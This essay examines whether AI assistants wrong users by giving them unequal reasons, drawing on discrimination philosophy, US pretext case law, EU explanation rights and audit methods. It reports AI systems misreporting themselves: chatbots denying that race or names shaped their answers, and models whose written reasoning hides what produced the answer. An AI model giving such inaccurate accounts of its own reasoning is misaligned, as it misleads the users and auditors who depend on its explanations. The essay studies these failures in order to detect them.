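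In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, when users had only hinted at their race, chatbots asked about its influence acknowledged it at most 7.7% of the time. With no sign of race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5% Black. For Black users, the average was 36.5% when it acknowledged the influence of race and 17.1% when it did not. Some denials may have been accurate, since GPT-4o mini's figures for university recommendations were almost identical with and without the signal (11.18% and 11.17%). When Wang and colleagues tried the easier question of whether the chatbot knew the user's name, ChatGPT said no to 39% of the people who had put their names in its settings.

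A developer who wanted to offer tailoring as a defence in an audit would therefore need better evidence than the assistant's own account of what it did. It would help if the assistant said in its reply which need it was responding to. Suppose Greg says he is nervous about managing his former colleagues, and Lakisha says she doubts that two projects are enough. The assistant could remind Greg how he handled disagreements on his projects, if he has described any, and could compare Lakisha's projects with the duties in the job advertisement. Both would get a yes, and if they read each other's replies, they could see why the assistant had given them different reasons.

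## The view that unequal reasons are a wrong in themselves

Suppose Lakisha likes the assistant's reply, prepares as well as Greg does and gets the job. People who think unequal reasons are wrong in themselves will say the assistant still wronged her, because she told it about her record and it answered with a guess about her character.

### Wrongs that do no harm

In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr use an imaginary case to defend the idea that an act can wrong people without harming them. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, is a racist who rejects applicants with dark skin, but she uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford. The applicants don't mind which university they attend, and nobody else loses a place. Helen hides what she is doing, so she doesn't encourage racism in anyone else. Most people will still think she wronged the applicants.

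A critic can reply that the applicants did lose a place at Cambridge, even if they got something equally good. So Slavny and Parr add a case in which the applicant loses nothing. A firm's staff vote on whether to appoint her, and one votes no because of her skin colour, knowing his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. This is closer to Lakisha's case, since the applicant gets the right answer and the objection is to a reason. But the voter's reason motivated his vote, whereas the reasons Lakisha heard may not have produced the yes she got.

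The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to resist such examples in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means, which depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of someone who saves a drowning person in the hope of a reward. The rescue is permissible even though the motive is unattractive. Similarly, one could say that the assistant was right to tell Lakisha to apply, and that its reasons only affect how much she should trust it.

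That argument defends the assistant's yes, but not the rest of its reply. The rescuer kept his motive to himself, whereas the assistant told Lakisha that she seems supportive, so the remark is part of what it did. Even someone who thinks motives never make an act wrong must still ask whether the assistant should have said that to her. Scanlon also makes an exception for discrimination. He allows that someone may be free to withhold a benefit, but not to withhold it because they regard the other person's race as inferior.

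### Reasons that demean

The reply could wrong Lakisha through its public meaning. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues that it is wrong to distinguish between people when doing so demeans any of them. To demean someone, in her sense, is to express, from a position of power over that person, that they are less worthy of concern and respect than others. What an act expresses depends on the speaker, the words and the context, including how people have treated the person's group in the past. Sacking a woman for the number of syllables in her surname would be absurd, but it would not express the same thing as sacking her for being a woman.

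Hellman thinks such acts have a correct interpretation, which may differ from how the people affected feel about them. So the reply may have demeaned Lakisha even though she liked it. The compliment "You seem supportive" probably demeans nobody on its own. But people have often praised women for helping leaders rather than for leading, and suggested that Black people get jobs for the sake of variety. When a reply makes both remarks and leaves out two successful projects, a reasonable reader could take it to mean that Lakisha's ability is not what counts. The same reply would be just as unhelpful to Greg, but it would not carry that message.

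The condition about power is harder to meet. Hellman's account fits an employer well, but an assistant can't promote or dismiss Lakisha, and she can stop using it. The philosopher Sophia Moreau rejects the condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her example is a student who keeps a classmate out of a study group because she is a woman. He demeans her although they have equal power. If Moreau is right, the assistant could also demean Lakisha without having power over her.

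Stephen Kershnar makes a more basic objection in his review *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*. He thinks an act wrongs someone only if it infringes a claim she has, such as a claim over her body or property, or perhaps if it treats her unfairly, and he argues that a demeaning act need not do either. He imagines a custom in which Black men tip their hats to white men but never the reverse. If everyone followed it voluntarily and nobody disapproved, he thinks it would be hard to see whom it wronged. Many people will think it still wrongs someone. But the remark to Lakisha is much milder, and people who agree about the custom could reasonably disagree about whether the remark wrongs her.

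### Reasons that ignore what someone has done

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson offers an account that fits Lakisha's case better. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone as a person. Respecting someone as a person includes respecting her autonomy, her capacity to shape her own life. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he says that to respect someone's autonomy when we judge her, we have to give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices through which she has made herself who she is, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.

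He gives the example of a former prisoner who applies to become a lawyer. If the licensing body rejects him because of his criminal record, despite obvious evidence that he has reformed, it treats him as though he had never tried to change. The wrong doesn't depend on his race or on any stereotype about it.

Lakisha's two projects are evidence of this sort. She chose to lead them, they bear directly on the job, and she had just told the assistant about them, but the reply left them out. However, Eidelson is writing about judgements, and the assistant may have given her record full weight when it decided to say yes. In that case it judged her as an individual but spoke to her as if it had not. To call that disrespectful, we have to extend his account from what someone thinks of a person to what they tell that person. This seems a natural step, since Lakisha can only respond to what the assistant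 tells her.

Eidelson thinks we can treat people as individuals without ignoring their race. It is disrespectful to rely on race alone when better evidence is available, but race can help us understand that evidence. For example, university staff are more likely to respond to white men who approach them for mentoring. If a student from another group has found several mentors, that may show more initiative than the same record would in a white man. An admissions committee that ignores this will underrate the student.

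So the assistant can respect Greg and Lakisha equally without giving them identical reasons. Suppose Lakisha says that she had to ask four managers before one let her lead a project, and she thinks her race was partly why. The assistant could tell her that this shows persistence, which it has no grounds for telling Greg. That reason would still be based on what she has done. But the assistant shouldn't assume from her name alone that she faced any such obstacle.

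### Reasons people need in order to act

People also need reasons so that they can challenge decisions, correct mistakes and plan. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this the basis of a moral right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have an important interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. If a bank tells an applicant how it assesses loans, she can prepare a better application. If it turns her down and tells her that its records show a missed payment, she can send proof that she paid.

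A person has this interest even if she never needs to act on it. Most people want to be able to see their medical records, and a hospital that locked one patient out of hers would treat her badly even if the records contained no mistakes. The argument can therefore explain how someone might be wronged without being worse off.

It applies to Lakisha only in part. The assistant is advising her, and the firm will make the decision, so her strongest claim to an explanation is against the firm. But she also needs to be able to correct her adviser. If the assistant had misread her message and thought she had led only one project, a reply like the one Greg got would have let her notice. The reply she got gives her no way to tell whether the assistant has understood her record.

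If Lakisha's manager asked the assistant whether to promote her and followed its advice, Vredenburgh's argument would fully apply. The assistant's reasons would then be part of how the firm decided, and Lakisha might need them to challenge the decision.

However, this argument requires only that the assistant give each person adequate reasons, which need not be equal. If Greg got five useful points about his record and Lakisha got three about hers, both could check the advice and prepare for the interview. Lakisha might still object to getting fewer, but she could not say that the assistant had left her unable to act for herself.

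### Hearing the same thing many times

A single remark about being supportive probably won't change how Lakisha sees herself, but she may ask an assistant about her career for years, and it may mention her warmth and her value to diversity each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrea Sangiovanni's account of what could be wrong with this. On this account, people have an interest in social recognition, or having others acknowledge their sense of who they are as valuable. Demeaning treatment can make it harder for them to value themselves.

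Moreau argues that people should have what she calls deliberative freedom, meaning that they can decide where to work or how to present themselves without constantly having to treat a trait such as race as a disadvantage. Lakisha asked whether to apply for a job. If assistants keep mentioning her race or gender in reply to such questions, she may have to think about them in decisions where Greg never has to think about his. Moreau is concerned with traits that count against someone, though, and the assistant presented Lakisha's as an advantage. She might still start to wonder whether firms would want her without it.

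Psychologists would need to follow users over time to find out whether assistants affect people in this way. The argument also comes close to the harm-based account, because damage to someone's confidence is a harm. Sangiovanni replies that this harm is special because it comes from what the treatment expresses. That may be right, but then the argument from repetition depends on the argument about demeaning treatment.

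Repetition makes it easier to say who is responsible. It is hard to blame any one speaker when thousands of people each make a slightly prejudiced remark, but when one model writes all the remarks, its developer can find the pattern and change it.

### Whether an assistant can disrespect anyone

An obvious objection is that an assistant may have no attitudes at all. Helen dislikes people with dark skin, and the voter wants to keep the applicant out. But if the assistant has no feelings or beliefs about Lakisha, it seems odd to say it disrespects her.

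Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, argues that discrimination can be wrong whatever the person's intentions. She thinks people who believe it is wrong only when the intentions are bad confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. She borrows an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a doctor who wants to kill a patient gives him a drug he wrongly believes is deadly, and it safely relieves the patient's pain. Giving the drug was the right thing to do even though the doctor is a bad person.

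People can also treat someone unfairly without meaning to. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because even a fair-minded director may hear a player differently after seeing who is playing. Hellman also discusses an owner who refuses to sell a house to a Black buyer. The owner is free to refuse for many reasons, such as deciding to stay, but if the buyer's race affected the decision, the owner wronged the buyer, even if the owner didn't intend it to.

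This applies quite easily to an assistant, because a name can change what a model writes without the model intending anything. But Hellman doesn't claim that race may never affect how we treat people, so someone still has to explain why this effect was unfair to Lakisha, for instance because the model left out her record.

A harder case for accounts based on meaning is a tourist who unknowingly uses a slur in a foreign language. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist could not have known its meaning, it is not clear that he wronged anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a reason to doubt that public meaning matters apart from harm and attitudes. An assistant with no attitudes seems to be in a similar position to the tourist.

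The people who build and deploy the assistant, by contrast, can run matched pairs before release and read published results such as those of Born and colleagues on negotiation advice. If they know about the differences and leave them in place, they can't plead ignorance, just as a tourist can't after learning what the word means and continuing to use it. On Eidelson's account, respecting people as equals includes trying to find out what their interests are, so a company that never checks how its assistant talks to different users could disrespect them without any hostility.

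This is a good answer to the objection, but it changes the complaint. Lakisha would now be objecting to a company's carelessness, and the reply is only a symptom of it. If the developer had tested thoroughly and her reply was a rare accident, it would be much harder to say that anyone had disrespected her. She could still say that the reply was demeaning in Hellman's sense, which doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

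US law has a similar difficulty. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, discusses whose intention should count when an AI system discriminates. The candidates could be the people whose past decisions became training data, the developers who chose the data, or the users. At least one federal court has held that a company supplying an AI system can be liable for a hiring decision as the employer's agent. In the 75 state and federal bills the chapter surveys, the most common approach to bias is to regulate what systems produce, for example by requiring tests or audits. This approach largely avoids the question of intention.

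### Making everyone's reasons worse

Suppose the developer removes the difference by having the assistant tell Greg that he seems supportive too, without mentioning his projects. The reasons are now equal, but Greg is worse off and Lakisha is no better off. If inequality was the whole problem, this change solves it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it applies to any view that treats equality as valuable in itself.

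The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) shows that a court can accept levelling down as a remedy. The case concerned spousal social security benefits. Before 1977, a wife could claim benefits on her husband's record automatically, but a husband had to prove that he depended on his wife for half his support. Congress dropped that test and began reducing the benefit by the amount of any government pension the claimant received. It exempted from this reduction people about to retire who would have qualified under the old rules, which brought back the difference between men and women for five years.

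Mathews, a retired postal worker, lost his whole benefit because of his pension, while a woman in his position would have kept hers. But Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exemption that protected her, nobody would get it. Mathews could therefore win his case without receiving any more money. The lower court thought this clause, if valid, would leave him without standing to sue.

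The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mathews could sue because he was claiming a right to equal treatment, not to a particular sum, and the government could satisfy that right by taking the benefit away from the favoured group. The Court said that discrimination can itself cause serious injury by perpetuating "archaic and stereotypic notions" or by marking a group as inferior. Mathews still lost, because the justices thought Congress had a good enough reason to protect people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.

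The decision helps explain why Lakisha might complain even if she had lost nothing she could measure. But it concerned a law passed by Congress, and the constitutional right to equal treatment on which Mathews relied binds governments, not the companies that make assistants. The decision also does not answer the moral objection. A court may have to choose between extending a benefit and withdrawing it, and may have no power to extend it, whereas a developer can give Lakisha better reasons.

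A better reply is that Lakisha has two complaints. The first is comparative, because Greg heard about his record and she didn't. The second is that the assistant ignored her record, which would be true even if Greg did not exist. Legal scholars disagree about whether discrimination can be a wrong of the second, non-comparative kind. In *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, Kenneth Simons argues that a complaint of discrimination is always about unjustified differences in treatment. Hellman replies in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that Simons assumes what he has to prove, and that discrimination can also wrong someone regardless of how others are treated.

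Levelling down, by ignoring Greg's record too, would remove only the comparative complaint. The assistant would then have failed to treat either of them as an individual, and two people would have a complaint instead of one. Greg's reply still matters because it is evidence that the assistant could have discussed Lakisha's record, and probably would have if she had given a different name. But the assistant owes her a reply that takes account of what she has done, not just one that matches his.

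This reply doesn't help when both users get good reasons but one gets slightly better ones, as when Greg gets five points and Lakisha gets three. Lakisha can then complain only that Greg's reasons were better than hers. That complaint seems weak if the gap happens once, and stronger if people with names like hers regularly get less, because the pattern then starts to suggest that their records deserve less attention.

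### Where the law requires reasons

The law sometimes gives people a right to reasons. Most US employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* explains that these employees have no general right to know why an employer has acted against them. A proposed New Jersey bill would entitle them to specific reasons when an automated tool contributed to the decision, which would give them more right to an explanation than if a person had decided alone.

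Credit is different because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but this did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

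In the European Union, the leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The Court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

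Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. If a decision significantly affects someone and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so people may have to wait longer before they can rely on the right in practice.

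None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to give different people equally good reasons. As Veldanda points out, people can all receive explanations without receiving equal ones. A lender could send one refused applicant a clear, friendly letter and another a curt list, and both might meet the legal minimum.

Regulation B limits such differences indirectly, because the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a lender refuses two people with identical files for the same main reasons, it can word their letters differently, but it can't tell one about her debts and the other about something that played no part in the decision. The Act also forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, and an applicant could argue that this includes the quality of the explanation.

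Lakisha could not use any of these rules against her assistant, because they apply to decisions that organisations make about people, mostly unfavourable ones, whereas she asked for advice and got a yes. If the firm later used an AI system to reject her application, she might have a legal right to an explanation in the EU, but not in most US workplaces.

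## The view that unequal reasons point to a hidden basis

Someone can doubt that the assistant harmed or wronged Lakisha and still want to know why her reply differed from Greg's. Suppose an examiner gives two identical essays a B. On one he writes "Clear argument, good use of sources", and on the other "A good effort for someone from your school". Both students got the grade they deserved, but the second comment suggests that the examiner considers a student's school when he grades. A head of department who saw both essays would therefore check the rest of the pile, starting with those on the border between a B and a C.

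People who hold this view read Lakisha's reply in the same way. If her supposed warmth helped to produce the yes, a woman who comes across as blunt, or who has led one project instead of two, may get a no where a man would get a yes. Comparing Greg's answer with Lakisha's can't reveal this, because both have records strong enough to get a yes anyway. But the reasons they were given already differ, so even someone who thinks reasons have no moral importance might want to check them for early signs of unequal answers elsewhere.

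The warning's usefulness depends on how reliably we can infer a hidden cause from a bad reason. US courts have drawn such inferences for more than fifty years, because employers who discriminate rarely admit it.

### How courts infer a motive

Percy Green, a Black civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas and took part in disruptive and illegal protests against its employment practices. When the company later advertised for qualified staff, it rejected him because of the protests. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court gave lower courts a three-step method for cases like his, where there is no direct evidence of a racial motive.

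The worker begins with a prima facie case, a showing strong enough that the employer must answer it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), she must show that she has a protected trait, that she was qualified, that the employer decided against her, and that someone without the trait fared better. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for its decision. Finally, the worker can try to prove that this reason is a pretext. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (Corbett, 2025) quotes the Court's word for such a pretext, a "coverup".

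Green had broken the law, so the company's stated reason was true. But the Court said he should have the chance to show that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done things just as serious. A true reason can therefore be a pretext if the employer applies it to only some people.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what the employer has to show. A state agency had dismissed a woman and kept a man, and its director testified that the three people he dismissed did not work well together. An appeals court required the agency to prove that this was its real reason and that the people it kept were better qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the employer bears only the burden of production, which means it must present evidence of a legitimate reason. The worker bears the burden of persuasion, the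 duty to convince the judge or jury, throughout the case. She can meet it with evidence that discrimination was the more likely motive, or by showing that the employer's explanation is "unworthy of credence".

The appeals court had feared that employers would make up respectable reasons. The justices thought this unlikely to hinder workers much, partly because an employer's explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, and workers can demand documents to test it.

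Two later cases settled what happens when an employer's explanation is false. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge did not believe the reasons a halfway house gave for dismissing Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, but thought the real cause might have been a personal grudge. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Hicks did not automatically win. A judge or jury who disbelieves an employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

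In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court corrected the opposite mistake. Sanderson fired Roger Reeves, aged 57, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records, and he produced evidence that his records were accurate. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because it wanted more proof that his age was the reason. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a prima facie case and proof that the employer's stated reason is false can together be enough to find discrimination. It reasoned that people who lie about something important often have something to hide, and that an employer knows better than anyone why it acted, so if its explanation fails, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left.

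### The usual signs of pretext

The best-known sign is a comparator, someone of a different identity in the same relevant position whom the employer treated better. Another is a changing explanation, as when a manager first blames a reorganisation and later, in court, blames poor performance. Courts also look at departures from procedure. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about housing, lists them among the evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025) adds suspicious timing and patterns of bias.

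The Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026) shows how a claim fails without such signs. Brandon Holloway, a white employee, had spent about $215 on petrol and a dinner for himself with his company card, and the company's auditors found that he had twice bypassed its purchasing department. He argued that the company would not have punished colleagues of another race in the same way, but he named no comparator and admitted that everything he had was "based off of how I feel". He also cited the timing of his dismissal, which came soon after he had, by his account, complained of discrimination. But the auditors had reported the second purchasing violation only weeks before the dismissal, which explained the timing equally well.

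### Twenty-nine questions to one

Courts use almost the same method in jury selection. US lawyers can use peremptory strikes to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using these strikes on the basis of race. If the defence makes a prima facie case of discrimination, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason for each strike, and the judge then decides whether that reason is the real one.

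Curtis Flowers, the defendant in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), was tried six times for the same four murders. Over the six trials, the prosecutor struck 41 of 42 potential Black jurors, according to the ABA Journal's *Kavanaugh opinion overturns conviction of black defendant for racial bias*. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Flowers v. Mississippi, No. 17-9572* reports that at the sixth trial the prosecution asked the five Black prospective jurors it struck a total of 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and asked the eleven seated white jurors a total of 12, about one each.

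The number of questions matters because the answers can supply reasons to object. A lawyer who asks someone 29 questions will probably learn something to object to, and the objection may be true. A white juror who is asked one question may have the same kind of relatives and the same doubts, but nobody will find out. Someone who compared only the stated reasons would see well-documented objections to the Black jurors and nothing against the white ones. In 2026 Justice Sotomayor raised a similar concern about another Mississippi case, observing that prosecutors had specially investigated well-qualified Black prospective jurors but not similar white ones, according to News From The States.

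The prosecution in Flowers's case said it had struck one of the five, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew people involved in the case, but it had accepted white jurors with similar connections. JURIST's *US Supreme Court holds racial bias in jury selection unconstitutional* (2019) explains that the Court's decision depended on her exclusion, because the Court found the stated reasons inadequate. The justices ruled 7–2 for Flowers, but they relied on all the evidence together and, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Flowers v. Mississippi* notes, declined to say whether any single fact would have been enough. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, called the case "likely one of a kind", according to The Federal Docket's *Flowers v. Mississippi (U.S. Supreme Court, June 2019)*.

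In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court left this test unchanged. At Terry Pitchford's murder trial in Mississippi, the prosecutor struck four of the five potential Black jurors. He said one had come back late to court, two had brothers with convictions for violence, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on without deciding whether it was genuine. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the defence must have a chance to argue that such reasons are pretexts. It added that comparing the struck jurors with similar white jurors is often the only way to prove pretext. The dissenters described the same three steps and mainly disputed whether Pitchford's lawyers had made that argument in time.

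People can easily repeat the trial judge's mistake with an AI assistant. Someone who reads only Lakisha's reply will find nothing offensive in it and may not ask whether the assistant says the same to people like Greg.

### The dispute over requiring pretext

Judges now disagree about whether a worker should have to prove pretext at all. The argument is mostly about summary judgment, in which a judge ends a case before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

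It grew out of *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a case about a different issue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that an Ohio agency had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not produced the extra evidence they required from majority-group plaintiffs, showing that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that requirement, holding that the standard of proof is the same for everyone (opinion reproduced in FindLaw, 2025).

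Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed but also criticized the *McDonnell Douglas* method itself. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, doesn't mention pretext. It prohibits decisions in which race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. So an employer can break the law even if its stated reason is genuine. A worker who has to show that the stated reason wasn't the real one therefore has to prove more than the statute requires.

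The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, acted on a similar idea in *Ismael v. Roundtree* in December 2025. As an employers' law firm explains on LexBlog, the court held that judges can't end a case merely because the worker has failed to disprove the employer's reason. They must also ask whether the rest of the evidence forms a "convincing mosaic" from which a jury could infer discrimination. The firm counts three other appeals courts that take this approach and eight that require proof that the employer's reason was a pretext. It doubts that the difference matters much, since evidence too weak to discredit the employer's reason will usually be too weak to show discrimination otherwise. The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged that it had never published a decision in which a worker failed to show pretext but got past summary judgment with a convincing mosaic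 of other evidence.

In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, workers face what Bloomberg Government calls a strict "pretext-plus" standard, under which they must prove both that the stated reason is false and that discrimination was the real motive. If that means they always need evidence beyond proof that the reason is false, the standard is hard to reconcile with *Reeves*. When Holloway asked the court to abandon *McDonnell Douglas* in August 2026, the judges said the court's own precedents prevented it. Judge Ho, joined by the chief judge, wrote separately that the method was "wrong" and that they would welcome a suitable case for reconsidering it. But in June, HR Dive reports, other judges on the court had kept the requirement that workers identify a similar colleague who was treated better.

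The Supreme Court has so far declined to settle the matter. It turned away one case in December 2025, and by October 2026 it had also refused to hear a fired Black career counsellor's suit, reported in Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. Corbett expects judges to end far fewer cases before trial if the justices abolish the method.

Both sides accept that exposing a false reason is one way to prove discrimination, and Justice Thomas is surely right that there are others, so an auditor should not clear an assistant just because its reasons look good. In Born and colleagues' study, models recommended lower salaries to women, which would be evidence of unequal treatment even if every recommendation had come with the same polite explanation. The rule in *Ames* is also worth copying. If an assistant praised Lakisha's record and told Greg that he seemed like a natural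 leader, Greg should need no more evidence than Lakisha to show unequal treatment.

### Testing for the signs in Greg's and Lakisha's replies

Lakisha's case would fail at the start in court because the assistant said yes. A worker who alleges pretext has already been rejected and uses the employer's reasons to explain the rejection. Lakisha has suffered no loss for the reasons to explain, so they can only help predict what happens in other cases. In other respects, an auditor can look for signs of pretext more easily than a court can.

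Greg is a better comparator than almost any worker or juror could be, because an auditor can use a matched pair to ensure that the two cases are alike, while lawyers can argue for years about whether two jurors were. The auditor can also run the test that the Court suggested for Green, by checking whether the assistant applies its reason to everyone it fits. If the assistant calls women supportive on no evidence, but never says the same of men whose messages describe helping colleagues through a difficult project, its use of the word would look like a response to the women's names.

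The explanation Lakisha gets may also change between the reply, the reasoning trace and the answer she gets when she asks why. Such changes would look bad in a manager, who can remember why he acted. In a model, some of them may be ordinary variation, so it is more useful to measure whether the explanations change more for her than for others. If the reply and the later explanation agree nine times in ten for Greg and only four times in ten for Lakisha, the difference is worth following up, though probably not if they also agree only four times in ten for Brad.

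Although an assistant has no staff handbook, an auditor can find its usual practice by sending the same request many times without a name. Suppose the assistant starts with the two projects in 95 of 100 runs without a name, 94 of 100 with Greg's name and 40 of 100 with Lakisha's. Lakisha's replies are then the unusual ones. If the figure without a name were 42 instead, the assistant would be treating Lakisha normally and giving Greg something extra. The gap between Greg and Lakisha would be the same size, but it would have a different explanation and might need a different fix.

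The lesson of *Flowers* applies when an assistant asks questions before it advises. It might ask Lakisha how she handles conflict, whether her colleagues like her and how she would manage the hours, but ask Greg nothing. It would then have more grounds for hesitating over her, all taken from her own answers. An auditor who supplied both users' answers in advance would miss this, so some tests need simulated users who reply to whatever the assistant asks.

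Lakisha could also test timing easily by asking her question unsigned, then again with her name at the bottom. The requirement in *Burdine* for a clear and specific explanation already counts against the reply she received, since she can check whether she has led two projects but not whether she "seems supportive".

Checking for many signs raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The auditor should choose the checks before seeing any results and then consider the results together, as the justices did in *Flowers*.

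### When the speaker may not know the true reason

This view borrows from law about people who hide their reasons. An employer who uses a pretext knows the true reason and gives another, but an AI assistant may not know the true reason or intend to conceal anything. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes this as a serious gap in the law, because some US rules prohibit only intentional discrimination, and AI may have "no discernable intent".

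The objection undermines both grounds the Court gave in *Reeves*. A false reason from an assistant need not be a lie, so it doesn't suggest that the assistant is hiding bias. The assistant also isn't clearly the best source on why it answered as it did, since a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced the answer. If models often give inaccurate reasons without any bias to hide, an inaccurate reason is weaker evidence of bias in a model than in a manager.

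Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 100 assistants let names influence their answers in close cases, and that 6 of those 10 give unequal reasons. Suppose 18 of the other 90 also appear to give unequal reasons. Only 6 of these 24 assistants have the hidden problem, so finding unequal reasons raises the probability of the problem from 10% to 25%. That justifies further tests but not a verdict. Now suppose an auditor uses placebo pairs to show that 15 of the 18 innocent cases are ordinary variation. Of the 9 assistants left, 6 have the problem, which raises the probability to about 67%. The decision in *Hicks* fits the 25% case well, because a discredited reason permitted an inference but did not require one.

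A defender of this view can answer the objection by asking about causes instead of motives. If a shop's scales show 500 grams when one customer weighs a bag and 480 when another weighs the same bag, something about the customers, or how they use the scales, is affecting the reading. Likewise, if many runs show that changing only the name changes the reasons, we can conclude, without guessing at anyone's state of mind, that the name affected what the model wrote.

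The name might change only the justification, after the record has settled the answer, or it might lower the model's estimate of how ready Lakisha is, but not enough to turn the yes into a no. An auditor could look for the second possibility by asking for a score as well as advice. If the assistant says yes to anyone above 60 and scores Greg at 78 and Lakisha at 70 on average, its estimates differ even though its answers match. If the scores are the same over many runs, the case for a hidden basis is much weaker, although asking for a score may change how the model approaches the question.

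This reply supports using the inference in an audit, but not necessarily in a lawsuit. In 2022 the US government accused Meta of intentional discrimination because its algorithms showed housing advertisements for mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black Facebook users. Meta quickly agreed to correct the system's results, so no one had to establish intent. Depending on the risk, the law scholar Yavar Bathaee would replace the search for intent with either negligence or strict liability, which requires no fault.

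Developers can also learn what their systems do not know, as Amazon did in 2015 when it found that a recruitment tool it had built, but not put to use, was marking down women's CVs. If a developer's own tests showed that names were changing the assistant's scores, and the developer kept telling the public that the assistant only adapted its tone, it would be giving a false reason while knowing the true one, which is a pretext in the ordinary sense.

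## Do stated reasons show what produced the answer?

People who treat a bad reason as a warning sign assume that an assistant's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which they do. A reason can be true, relevant and polite and still be unfaithful. For example, an assistant might tell Greg to apply because he has led two projects, when it would have given the same answer to any man who asked.

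*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out what produced its answer. The researchers put hints in prompts that pushed models towards particular answers. The models changed their answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the hints. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before answering, so later researchers have had to test these models too.

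The earlier invented example of 100 assistants, 10 of which let names influence their answers in close cases, shows why faithfulness matters so much. Equal reasons would be mildly reassuring, because 4 of the 76 assistants that give them have the hidden problem, which lowers its probability from 10% to about 5%. But if the hidden influence did not affect the reasons, unequal reasons would turn up by chance at the same rate in both groups, in 2 of the 10 assistants with the problem and 18 of the 90 without it. The probability would then stay at 10% whatever the auditor found.

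### Hiring decisions that never mention race or gender

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates for a job. Their main tests used real information technology CVs, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included a warning against bias. When the prompt contained little else, the warnings worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups.

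The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture mentioned diversity, which might have explained the gaps, but they remained after the researchers deleted those phrases.

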